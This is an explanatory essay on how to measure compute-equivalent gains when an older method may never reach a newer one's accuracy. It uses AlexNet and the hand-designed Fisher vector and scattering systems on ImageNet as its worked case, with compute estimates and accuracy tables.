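# Compute-equivalent gains when the older method never reaches the newer method's accuracy

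## What is a compute-equivalent gain, and why does 2012 pose a problem for it?

A compute-equivalent gain measures progress in machine learning as the number of times more training computation an older method would need to perform as well as a newer one. If the older method needs ten times as much, the gain is 10. Researchers use the measure to put better algorithms on the same scale as bigger computers, and people who forecast AI progress multiply the gains together over the years. All of this depends on the older method being able to catch up if given enough computation.

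A compute-equivalent gain assumes that the older method could match the newer one's accuracy with enough computation, which may be false for the best-known advance in the field. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, now called AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that it got 17.0% of the test images from a 2010 contest wrong, while the best previously published method got 25.7% wrong. Nobody knows how much more computation the older method would have needed to reach 17.0%. It might have needed a thousand or a million times as much, or no amount might have been enough.

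### The contest and the network

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check the matches. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of a yearly contest based on the collection, reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The contest began in 2010 and used a smaller part of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and a little over 1.2 million training images (1,261,406 in 2010, 1,281,167 in 2012). Teams trained their programs on these images, then submitted guesses for test images whose labels they could not see. The organisers later released the labels for the 2010 test images, so researchers outside the contest could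 score their methods on them. The classification contest lasted until 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says the contest had by then essentially served its purpose as a benchmark.

Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine which of the two the label refers to. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which the right label is missing from all five guesses. Top-1 error is stricter, because only the program's most confident guess counts. On the 2010 images, AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5%, against 45.7% for the older method. Accuracy is 100% minus the error, and AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on those images was 83.0%.

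AlexNet also won the 2012 contest, which used different test images, by a similar margin. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, and it had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first is to count the operations. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. That number doubles because a multiplication and an addition count separately, and it triples because training also runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through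 the whole set gives roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second method uses the hardware and training time. Two graphics processors ran for five to six days, and if they achieved a third of their top speed, they performed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two results agree well, though OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images as the baseline for measuring later progress.

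A FLOP figure of this kind covers one finished training run. It leaves out earlier trial runs and human work. Leaving out human work matters when comparing AlexNet with the older methods, because people had spent years designing by hand what AlexNet learned in a week.

### The ratio

The term "compute-equivalent gain" (CEG) comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. There is no obvious way to compare a ten-point increase on a mathematics test with a ten-point increase on a multiple-choice quiz, so they converted both into training compute. To calculate the CEG, they take a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and measure the new performance. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without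 the improvement would need to perform equally well. The CEG is C′/C. In their toy example, the improvement raises performance as much as five times the training compute would, so the CEG is 5.

Davidson and colleagues were studying techniques that developers apply after the main training run, but the idea carries over directly to a comparison of two training methods. Choose a target accuracy a, the level at which to compare them. Let C_old(a) be the smallest training compute with which the older method reaches a, and C_new(a) the smallest with which the newer one does. Then

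CEG(a) = C_old(a) / C_new(a).

The definition uses the smallest amount of compute because a training run can use more than it needs. The other inputs, such as training data, also need to be stated, because an older method limited to the contest's training images could have a different C_old(a) than it would with ten times as many.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give an ordinary example. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, needed 4.3 times less, and by 2019 the best network needed 44 times less. GoogLeNet took 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass used about 2.6 times as much compute. So if AlexNet's training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, GoogLeNet needed around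 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and the CEG at this target is 4.3. Both compute figures come from actual training runs.

Often C_old(a) does not come from a real run, so estimating it takes some guesswork. Davidson and colleagues could frequently give only a lower bound on the gain. For instance, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, a model without such tools that had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20. A bound like this requires only one larger model of the older kind that did worse. The comparison doesn't show whether a still larger one would have caught up.

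### From one number to a function

Nothing guarantees that the ratio is the same at every target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown's training curves contain a striking example in VGG-11, another network of the years after AlexNet. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet reached, so that its gain over AlexNet is below 1 at all of them. And yet it ended up more accurate. Someone who looked only at the ratio would call VGG-11 a step backwards. (Each curve follows a network of one fixed size through one run, so the comparison does not tell what a larger AlexNet could have done.)

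*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function. Let A be the older algorithm and A′ the newer one, where "algorithm" covers everything about the training except the amount of compute. The CEG function f is defined so that, for every C in its domain, A′ trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A trained with compute C. The value of f at one chosen level of compute is the CEG multiplier, the familiar single number. If a is the accuracy that A reaches with compute C, and A could not have reached it with less, then f(C) equals the ratio above, C_old(a)/C_new(a).

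For some pairs of algorithms f is nearly constant, while for others it climbs steeply. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the newer Transformer, and found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the difference by supposing that capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute is a straight line. An improvement that shifts the whole line saves the same factor of compute at every level of capability, whereas one that makes the line steeper saves more at higher levels. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates innovations that help at any scale from those whose main benefit appears only with more compute.

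A function handles this kind of variation well, but the comparison still fails if the older method never reaches the target accuracy. The fraction's numerator, C_old(a), is the smallest amount of compute that brings the older method to accuracy a. If no amount is enough, C_old(a) is undefined, and so is the fraction.

This is easy to miss when f is written as a function of compute. Suppose an older method approaches 80% accuracy but never passes it, and a newer method reaches 80% with a modest amount of compute. Then f(C) is defined for every amount of compute C that one might use on the older method. It keeps growing because the older method's compute rises without limit while the newer method's stays below that modest amount. But no value of C corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, so the same function, written in terms of accuracy, is undefined above 80%.

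Researchers describe this problem in different terms. Gundlach and colleagues list it among their edge cases. If an algorithm plateaus, they write, the CEG function "may be undefined at some thresholds", or, informally, the algorithm would need "infinite" compute. They cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who write more cautiously that early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match today's best. Better algorithms therefore appear to explain nearly all of the progress when the target is hard, while much of it appears to come from bigger computers when the target is easy. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of performance, but they don't quantify the reduction because the question is "less tractable". This wording assumes that there is a number to find, which depends on what the older methods could have done with more compute.

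### Two paradigms

The 2012 contest included methods from two paradigms, which are families of methods that share a basic design. In the older one, people decide which properties of an image, called features, a program should compute. The winners of the 2010 contest, from NEC Labs, used two standard recipes for describing small patches of a picture, re-encoded the results, and trained a classifier on the resulting numbers. The runner-up of 2012 relied on Fisher vectors, which summarise all the patches of an image in one long list of numbers. In systems like these, only the final classifier learns from the labels. AlexNet, which belongs to the other paradigm, received the raw colour values of the pixels, and training shaped every stage of its processing, including the features.

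Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and the later entries support this. The vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

The difference in design is a reason to suspect that the older method's accuracy has a ceiling. With more compute, the older kind of system can use more features and train its classifier more thoroughly, but the rules for computing those features stay as people wrote them. If the rules discard information that the classifier needs, more training can't recover it. Much longer lists of features might still have been enough, though, and a change of paradigm does not by itself make the ratio undefined. Davidson and colleagues point out that the relation between compute and capability depends on the family of models, so any CEG is relative to a family. GoogLeNet and AlexNet belong to the same family, and their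 ratio caused no difficulty.

### Why forecasters want the ratio

Compute is a useful common unit because people can count it, price it and project its growth. Forecasters also combine it with algorithmic gains into "effective compute", the amount of computation that would give the same performance if algorithms had not improved since some base year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for OpenAI's language models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, physical training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, or about 80 times as efficient over four years. Multiplying the two gives an increase in effective compute of about 800,000 times.

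The conventional model multiplies training compute by a single factor for algorithms that applies at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this model as C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the state of algorithms and T is training compute, and rejects it because Gundlach and colleagues' results show that A depends on T. A factor measured at one scale can therefore be wrong at another, but for the step to AlexNet, the factor may not exist.

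Estimates with a base year of 2012 avoid this problem because they start from AlexNet and cover only later progress. An estimate with a base year of 2010 would also have to include the gain from hand-designed features to AlexNet. The total is the product of the gains at each step, so if that gain is undefined, the total is too. Forecasters face the same problem when they ask how much compute today's methods would need for an ability that no system yet has. They usually answer with a very large number, though it's possible that no amount would be enough, just as hand-designed features might never have reached AlexNet's accuracy with any amount of compute.

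## How accurate did hand-designed features become, and at what compute?

By 2013 researchers had brought hand-designed features, with a little help from training, to a top-5 accuracy of 79.2% on the 2010 test images, compared with AlexNet's 83.0%. Judging by the machines they reported, they used roughly as much compute as AlexNet or less, and the systems of 2011 used far less. The recorded results for hand-designed features therefore extend only to a modest scale.

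### From a photograph to a Fisher vector

The strongest systems of the older paradigm used Fisher vectors, and *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes them in full. The method first shrinks the photograph to about 100,000 pixels. It then takes a patch 24 pixels wide at every fourth pixel and repeats this at five scales, which gives around 10,000 overlapping patches. For each patch it computes a descriptor, a short list of numbers, using a hand-designed rule. The usual rule is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT divides the patch into four by four cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives 128 numbers, which a standard statistical compression reduces to 64. A second descriptor records colour.

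The program also fits a Gaussian mixture to about a million descriptors from the training images, to model what patches look like in general. The mixture consists of K bell-shaped distributions, called components, that together cover the space of descriptors. Component k has a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k. This step does not use the labels.

The Fisher vector records how the patches of one photograph deviate from that general description. Let x_1 to x_T be the photograph's descriptors, and let γ_t(k) be the degree to which patch t belongs to component k. For every component the program computes two averages:

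u_k = 1/(T√w_k) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

v_k = 1/(T√(2w_k)) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · [(x_t − μ_k)²/σ_k² − 1]

The average u_k measures how far, and in which direction, the photograph's patches lie from the component's centre. The average v_k measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual. If the photograph contained exactly the usual mix of patches, both would be close to zero. Each average has D numbers, one for every number in a descriptor, so the whole vector has 2DK. (The full derivation takes the gradient of the mixture's log-likelihood with respect to all its parameters. That adds one number per component, for the weight, and gives (2D + 1)K. Researchers usually leave the extra numbers out because they add little accuracy.)

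Summing over all the patches, which researchers call pooling, discards their positions, so shuffling a photograph's patches would not change its Fisher vector. To keep some of the layout, a program can compute one vector for the whole image and one each for its top, middle and bottom, then join the four. With R regions, the joined vector has length 2DKR, which is 524,288 when D = 64, K = 1,024 and R = 4.

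The program then replaces each number with its square root, keeping the sign, and scales the whole vector to length one. Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010) introduced both adjustments. Sánchez and colleagues tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 images in 20 categories. Together with the division into regions, the adjustments raised the mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a system ranks images, from 49.6 to 61.8 with negligible extra computation.

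Only the last stage learns from the labels. For each of the 1,000 categories, training finds a linear classifier, a set of weights that turns the Fisher vector into a single score. The five categories with the highest scores are the system's five guesses. Each classifier has 524,288 weights, so the classifiers for one descriptor type have more than 500 million in total, compared with 60 million parameters in all of AlexNet. But the older systems' weights are all in one layer, on top of features that training cannot change.

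### The contest results

The NEC team won in 2010 with a top-5 accuracy of 71.8%, from a combination of six sub-systems that used different descriptors and encodings. A year later two researchers at Xerox, Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, reached 74.3% on the same test images with Fisher vectors of SIFT and colour. That is the 25.7% error which AlexNet's makers quoted as the best published result before theirs. (The 2013 article gives 74.5% for the same system.)

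Xerox also won the 2011 contest, with an error of 25.8%, and in 2012 the runner-up's error was 26.2%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the contest's categories changed. Russakovsky and colleagues record that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 more in 2012 with breeds of dog. The slides for a 2013 Oxford paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, give results on both the 2010 and 2012 images. Their ordinary Fisher vector system scored 76.4% on the 2010 images and 72.7% on the 2012 images, a drop of 3.7 points. AlexNet dropped 1.2 points, from 83.0% to 81.8%. A flat error rate from 2010 to 2012 can therefore hide real improvement, and the size of AlexNet's lead depends on which year's images are used.

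In 2012, AlexNet had an error of 16.4% on the data that every team received, which is the fair figure to compare with 26.2%. The often-quoted 15.3% relied on extra training images from the wider ImageNet collection. The 16.4% came from averaging five networks, according to the Oxford slides, and a single network had an error of 18.2%. The estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers the training of one network.

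The 2010 images allow a fairer comparison, because a single network produced the 83.0%. A small mismatch remains because the AlexNet team averaged the network's predictions over several altered copies of each test image. Without this, its accuracy was 81.7%. The team also enlarged the training set with altered copies, which the Fisher vector teams did not do.

### Did accuracy level off?

The closest thing to a scaling curve for the older method comes from experiments that enlarged one part of the pipeline at a time. Sánchez and Perronnin started with a reduced system that used only SIFT, 1,000 patches per image and no regions. Increasing the number of components from 16 to 256, which lengthens the vectors, raised its accuracy on the 1,000 categories from 32.7% to 46.2%. The longer vectors helped less when the system had only 10 categories to tell apart, raising accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2%.

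Dividing the image into eight regions then raised the accuracy to 56.1%. Using ten times as many patches, four times as many components and four times as many training passes, but four regions instead of eight, raised it to 67.9%. Adding colour descriptors raised it to 74.3%. Accuracy shows no sign of a ceiling in this sequence, but several things changed at once in the later steps, and the last step added a new kind of feature, which is different from adding computation.

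The results from 2013 look flatter. Using both SIFT and colour, Sánchez and colleagues got 64.2% with vectors of about 4,000 numbers and 73.1% with about 64,000. The 2011 system, whose two vectors came to about a million numbers, got 74.3%. Accuracy therefore rose 8.9 points with the first sixteenfold increase in length and only 1.2 with the next. These figures are not good evidence of a plateau, because they did not all come from the same recipe. The recipe clearly matters, since the ordinary Fisher vectors of Simonyan and colleagues reached 76.4% with about 82,000 numbers for SIFT, less than a sixth of the length used in 2011. Sánchez and colleagues stayed with the shorter vectors in 2013 because the longer ones required significantly more computing resources.

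Experiments that varied one quantity and held the rest fixed do show diminishing returns. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Sánchez and colleagues increased the number of patches per image from 250 to 1,000, 2,300 and then 9,200, and the score rose from 52.9 to 58.1, 60.3 and 61.8. The closest evidence on training compute is a remark in the 2011 paper that, with the features fixed, ten times as many training passes added only one or two points.

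However, accuracy can level off as one input grows because another input is limiting it. Sánchez and Perronnin trained classifiers on Flickr photographs and increased the training set from 45,000 images to 926,000. The score rose by 0.6 points with 16 components and by 5.3 points with 256. Someone who had tested only 16 components would have concluded that more data was nearly useless.

Before Fisher vectors, most systems used a "bag of visual words", which counts how many image patches fall into each component. In the comparison by Sánchez and colleagues on PASCAL VOC 2007, this method did best with about 32,000 components, where it scored 56.7. Fisher vectors scored 56.5 with 16 components and 61.8 with 256. The two encodings therefore scored about the same when the bag of words had about 2,000 times as many components, and the bag of words never reached 61.8 in the range tested. Its apparent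 ceiling was a limit of that encoding, at least five points below what hand-designed features could reach. So even when both methods use hand-designed features, there may be no figure for the compute the older one would need to match the newer one.

### A second layer

Simonyan and colleagues found another way past the Fisher vector's apparent limit. An ordinary Fisher vector pools descriptors of small patches over the whole image, so it cannot represent how the patches combine into larger structures. Their "deep Fisher network" first computes a Fisher vector for each of many small, overlapping regions, compresses it, and joins it to those of its neighbours in a two-by-two block. It then uses the results as descriptors for a second Gaussian mixture and a Fisher vector of the whole image.

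On the 2010 test images, the first round alone gave 76.4%, the second alone gave 77.7%, and the two together gave 79.2%. The combined system was 3.8 points behind AlexNet, or 2.5 points if neither system averages over altered copies of the test images. The gain from the second round was larger with SIFT only, from 68.5% to 73.7%.

The compression step makes this a borderline case of a feature-engineered method. It uses classifiers trained on the labels to reduce each region's vector to 1,000 category scores, so the final classifier is not the only part that learns from the labels. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the design "predominantly hand-designed with relatively few parameters learned". Later hybrids trained more of their layers.

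The hand-designed features also held some information that AlexNet was not using. When Simonyan and colleagues multiplied the deep Fisher network's category probabilities by those of their own copy of AlexNet, accuracy rose to 85.6%, from 83.2% for the copy alone. This makes it harder to argue that the features were simply a poorer version of what AlexNet had learned, though it doesn't show whether they held enough information to reach 83% accuracy by themselves.

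Whether the older paradigm levelled off depends on what counts as the older method. Accuracy seems to level off for a fixed set of features and one way of encoding them. But the best results above for hand-designed features as a whole kept improving, from 71.8% in 2010 to 74.3% in 2011 and 79.2% in 2013. Much of that rise came from new ideas, such as the second layer. A compute-equivalent gain leaves these out because it holds the older design fixed.

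### How much compute did the older systems use?

The papers report the machines used and the number of days they ran, which is enough to estimate training compute to within about an order of magnitude. The main uncertainty is the processors' actual speed. A processor core at the time ran at about 2.5 billion cycles per second and could do at most 8 ordinary operations per cycle (16 on the newest chips), for a peak of 20 to 40 billion operations per second. Programs that spend much of their time fetching data run at only a fraction of that speed. The estimates below assume 1 to 10 billion operations per second per core.

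Sánchez and Perronnin report 3.5 days of training per descriptor type on one machine with 16 processing units. The machine had two four-core chips, so the 16 units were probably 8 physical cores, each counted twice. Training for two descriptor types would then take 56 core-days, or 4.8 million core-seconds, and use between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Counting the operations provides a check on this estimate. Training one classifier took 200 passes, each using about 1,260 images of its category and as many others. Each image requires about four operations per weight, two to compute the score and two to correct the weights. Over 1,000 categories and 524,288 weights, the total is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per descriptor type. This stage took 1.5 days, which implies about 1 billion operations per second per core, the bottom of the assumed range. Comparing 10,000 patches per image with 1,024 components,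 at about four operations for each of the 64 numbers, adds another 3.3 × 10¹⁵ over the training set. For both descriptor types, the two stages total 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting the computation of the descriptors themselves. A total of one or two times 10¹⁶ FLOP seems a reasonable guess.

For the deep Fisher network with SIFT and colour, the slides give two to three days on 200 cores. That is 35 to 52 million core-seconds, or between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (The paper's own figure of about one day covers SIFT only and starts from descriptors already computed.)

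| System | Top-5 accuracy, 2010 test images | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, 2010 | 71.8% | no estimate |
| Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011 | 74.3% | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Simonyan and colleagues, one layer, 2013 | 76.4% | no estimate |
| Simonyan and colleagues, two layers, 2013 | 79.2% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 83.0% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

AlexNet thus used roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute as the published method it beat, so part of its 8.7-point lead may have come from the extra compute rather than the design. The deep Fisher network is a closer match in compute, since AlexNet used about 1 to 14 times as much.

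These figures put almost no lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Showing that the gain is greater than 10 would require an older-style run that used ten times AlexNet's compute and still fell short of 83.0%. The largest older-style run in the table used between 0.07 and 1.1 times AlexNet's compute, so its failure to reach 83.0% shows only that the gain is greater than some number in that range. The true gain could be 5 or a million, or it might not exist because no amount of compute would get the older method to 83.0%.

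Storage and disk speed, which a FLOP count does not measure, gave the Xerox researchers a practical reason to stop where they did. At 524,288 numbers each, the Fisher vectors for the 2010 contest's images would have filled about 2.8 terabytes for a single descriptor type. Even with vectors half that long, their machine could keep only one of its 16 processing units busy, because it spent the rest of the time reading from disk. They made training possible by compressing the vectors by a factor of 64 or more.

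AlexNet used 10 to 100 times more compute than the 2011 system and scored 8.7 points higher. With that much compute, the 2011 system could have used more training passes, which added one or two points for each tenfold increase, or longer vectors. Sixteenfold increases in length added 13.5 and 8.9 points when vectors were short, but the increase that reached the 2011 system's length added only 1.2. The small gains from extra passes and from this last increase make it unlikely that the 2011 design would have matched AlexNet's accuracy with the same compute. However, the 1.2-point gain comes from comparing two different recipes, and none of these teams trained a system large enough to test this directly.

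## Did hand-designed features ever reach AlexNet's accuracy later?

Hand-designed features eventually matched AlexNet in systems that also learned a stage between the features and the classifier. Fisher vectors, the features that AlexNet beat in 2012, came within a point or two of AlexNet's accuracy once researchers trained several layers on top of them. Whether the older method caught up depends on how much learning still counts as part of it.

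### Which AlexNet?

The later experiments use the 2012 contest's images, on which a single AlexNet scored 81.8%, compared with 83.0% on the 2010 images. Even 81.8% is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because AlexNet averaged its predictions over altered copies of each image, while the later papers mostly test one central crop. Averaging added 1.3 points on the 2010 images, so without it AlexNet should score about 80.5% on the 2012 images. *Fisher Kernel for Deep Neural Activations* (2014) reports 80.4% for a near-copy of the network.

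Other versions of AlexNet score slightly lower. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) lists AlexNet at 80.1%, and *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that scores 79.1%. The AlexNet scores span only 1.3 points in all, but one of the systems below scores within that range.

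### Trained layers on Fisher vectors

Florent Perronnin, who had worked on the 2011 Xerox system, returned to Fisher vectors after AlexNet's win. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks* (Perronnin and Larlus, 2015) replaced the convolutional layers with a Fisher vector and trained fully connected layers on top of it instead of the usual linear classifier.

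*What is the right way to represent document images?* (2016) reuses the design on scanned documents and gives its dimensions. The program compresses each SIFT descriptor to 77 numbers, then adds three for the patch's position and size to keep a rough record of the layout. The Gaussian mixture has 256 components, so the Fisher vector has 2 × 80 × 256 = 40,960 numbers. These pass through layers of 4,096 units, which set negative values to zero, and a last layer gives one score per category. Training uses the labels to adjust all these layers together, with dropout, a technique from AlexNet that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The program computes the descriptors and fits the Gaussian mixture without using the labels.

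On ImageNet, with four fully connected layers, the hybrid scored 78.4% on a single crop, a figure that Oyallon and colleagues obtained by private communication. That is 0.7 to 2.0 points below the copies of AlexNet. Simonyan and colleagues' ordinary Fisher vectors, with linear classifiers, had scored 72.7% on the 2012 images. The two systems differ in other ways too, but it looks as though better classifiers closed most of the gap to AlexNet while the features stayed hand-designed. (The table in Oyallon and colleagues makes the improvement look smaller, because it gives 74.3% for Fisher vectors with a linear classifier. Sánchez and Perronnin measured that figure on the 2010 images.)

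Perronnin and Larlus say that the hybrid avoids the heavy computation of convolutional networks, and a rough count supports them. With the dimensions above, four layers would have about 205 million weights. Each image would need one multiply-and-add per weight, compared with 750 million for AlexNet. If training took 90 passes, as AlexNet's did, the total would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a third of AlexNet's. The number of passes is a guess, and the ImageNet version may have compressed the Fisher vectors first, which would lower the total. Computing the Fisher vectors adds little, since this only needs to happen once if the results are stored.

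### Wavelets with a learned stage

The scattering transform is a hand-designed alternative to SIFT that discards much less of the information in a patch. It uses wavelets, small ripple-shaped filters that respond to changes of a particular size and direction. The program slides a wavelet ψ₁ over the image x, keeps the strength of each response, and averages over a neighbourhood with a blurring filter φ. Writing ⋆ for the sliding operation, the result is

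|x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ.

The averaging blurs fine detail, so the program also applies a coarser wavelet ψ₂ to the responses before averaging them:

||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ.

Oyallon and colleagues use filters of four sizes and eight directions, none of which needs training, to get 1,251 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions. The transform is also fast. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) reports 1.73 seconds for 128 images on a graphics processor. At that rate, the whole training set would take about five hours.

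An image can be almost fully recovered from its scattering features, but this helps little with classification without more learning. Zarka and colleagues report that a linear classifier on these features reaches only 44.7% accuracy, far below Fisher vectors. A classifier like AlexNet's, with two hidden layers of 4,096 units, raises this to 65.3%, which still leaves about a third of the answers wrong.

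Adding a learned stage before the classifier raised accuracy substantially. Oyallon and colleagues inserted three trained layers that process each of the 14 × 14 positions separately, and reached 79.6% top-5 accuracy. They describe this as AlexNet's accuracy. It is higher than the AlexNet copy's 79.1% but lower than the 80.1% they list for AlexNet itself. On top-1 accuracy, their system is slightly ahead of AlexNet, with 57.0% against 56.9%.

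Zarka and colleagues wanted a learned stage that they could analyse mathematically, so they used a dictionary, a matrix D with 2,048 columns. At each position, the program approximates the scattering numbers β by a combination of a few columns. It looks for weights α, none of them negative, that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ_m α_m.

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. After training, only about 4% of the weights are non-zero, and the approximation leaves out nearly half of the signal's energy. The program finds the weights in 12 steps, each of which works like a layer of a neural network:

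α_n = max(0, α_{n−1} + Dᵀ(β − Dα_{n−1}) − λ_n),

where the threshold λ_n shrinks from step to step. The labels shape the dictionary, the final threshold, the classifier and a preliminary compression of the scattering numbers from 1,539 to 256 per position.

This system scored 81.0%, above every single-crop figure for AlexNet given here. When a separate matrix was also learned in place of Dᵀ, the score rose to 83.7%, but the steps no longer solved the minimisation problem. With the original dictionary but a linear classifier, the score was 73.7%.

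The learned stage is hard to classify as small or large. The dictionary has about 500,000 parameters, against 2.5 million in AlexNet's convolutional layers. The compression adds 3.5 million, but removing it lowers accuracy by less than two points, while removing the sparse coding lowers it by almost 16. But the system uses more compute than AlexNet. Twelve steps with a 256 × 2,048 matrix at 196 positions, plus the compression, take about 3.2 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. Over the 160 training passes that Zarka and colleagues used, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, eight times AlexNet's training compute, excluding the wavelets and the classifier.

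### Raw patches

Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) used a much simpler method in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. They cut 2,048 random patches from the training images as a fixed dictionary and rescaled them so that their pixel values were roughly uncorrelated. For every patch of a new image, the program recorded which 40% of the dictionary entries were nearest. It then summed these records over regions of the image and passed the sums to a linear classifier.

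The accuracy was 54.3% with images shrunk to 64 pixels across and 57.4% at 128 pixels. A softer way of recording the nearest entries gave 57.6%. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier gave 62.1% with the 64-pixel images. Thiry and colleagues present this as better than all earlier methods without learned features, but their comparison leaves out Fisher vectors, which had scored about 15 points higher with a linear classifier.

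The same method nearly matched AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A linear classifier got 85.6% of these right with 10,000 patches and 86.7% with 60,000. With a hidden layer, the method got 88.5%, compared with 89.1% for AlexNet. When Thiry and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 patches on the labels, accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, the version with a hidden layer was at least 17 points behind AlexNet. This gap doesn't show that the method had plateaued, because limited computing resources restricted the ImageNet experiments to few patches and small images, and doubling the image width had already added three points.

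### Learned features without layout

Besides relying on SIFT, Fisher vectors are limited because they pool small patches and mostly ignore where those patches are. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how much this second limitation matters by keeping it and learning everything else. Their networks, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network from 2015, altered so that each feature depends on one small square of the image. A linear classifier scores the categories for each square, and the network averages the scores over the whole image.

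The BagNet scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, with patches 17 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide. With 33-pixel patches it scored 87.6%. An image's patches therefore contain enough information to match AlexNet even without their positions. If Fisher vectors can't reach AlexNet's accuracy, the cause is more likely the way they describe patches and combine the descriptions than the loss of layout. Brendel and Bethge do not give the training compute. In use, BagNets processed 155 images per second, compared with 570 for the ordinary ResNet-50, so restricting the network to small patches did not make it faster.

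### Where does the older paradigm end?

The table orders these systems by how much of each one the labels shape.

| System | Fixed before training on labels | Learned from labels | Top-5 accuracy, 2012 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, Zarka and colleagues | Wavelet features | Linear classifier | 44.7% |
| Raw patches, Thiry and colleagues | Patch dictionary and encoding | Linear classifier | 57.6% |
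| Fisher vectors, Simonyan and colleagues | Descriptors and mixture | Linear classifier | 72.7% |
| Raw patches, Thiry and colleagues | Patch dictionary and encoding | Classifier with one hidden layer | 62.1% |
| Scattering, Zarka and colleagues | Wavelet features | Classifier with two hidden layers | 65.3% |
| Fisher vector hybrid, Perronnin and Larlus | Descriptors and mixture | Four fully connected layers | 78.4% |
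| Scattering, Oyallon and colleagues | Wavelet features | Three local layers and classifier | 79.6% |
| Scattering, Zarka and colleagues | Wavelet features | Compression, dictionary and classifier | 81.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels, Brendel and Bethge | Patch size and averaging | All features and classifier | 80.5% |
| Copies of AlexNet | Arrangement of layers | All features and classifier | 79.1–80.4% |

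Fisher vectors with a linear classifier beat scattering with two hidden layers, so accuracy depends on the features as well as on the amount of learning. But every system in the table that reached 79% had at least one learned stage before the final classifier.

These systems show that a compute-equivalent gain depends on what counts as the older method. If we redefine C_old(a) as the minimum over a family of methods, adding methods to the family can lower it but never raise it. If the family includes only hand-designed features with a linear classifier, nothing in the table comes within six points of AlexNet, and C_old is unknown. If the classifier can have several layers, Fisher vectors reach 78.4%, perhaps with less compute than AlexNet, so the gain at that accuracy could be below 1.

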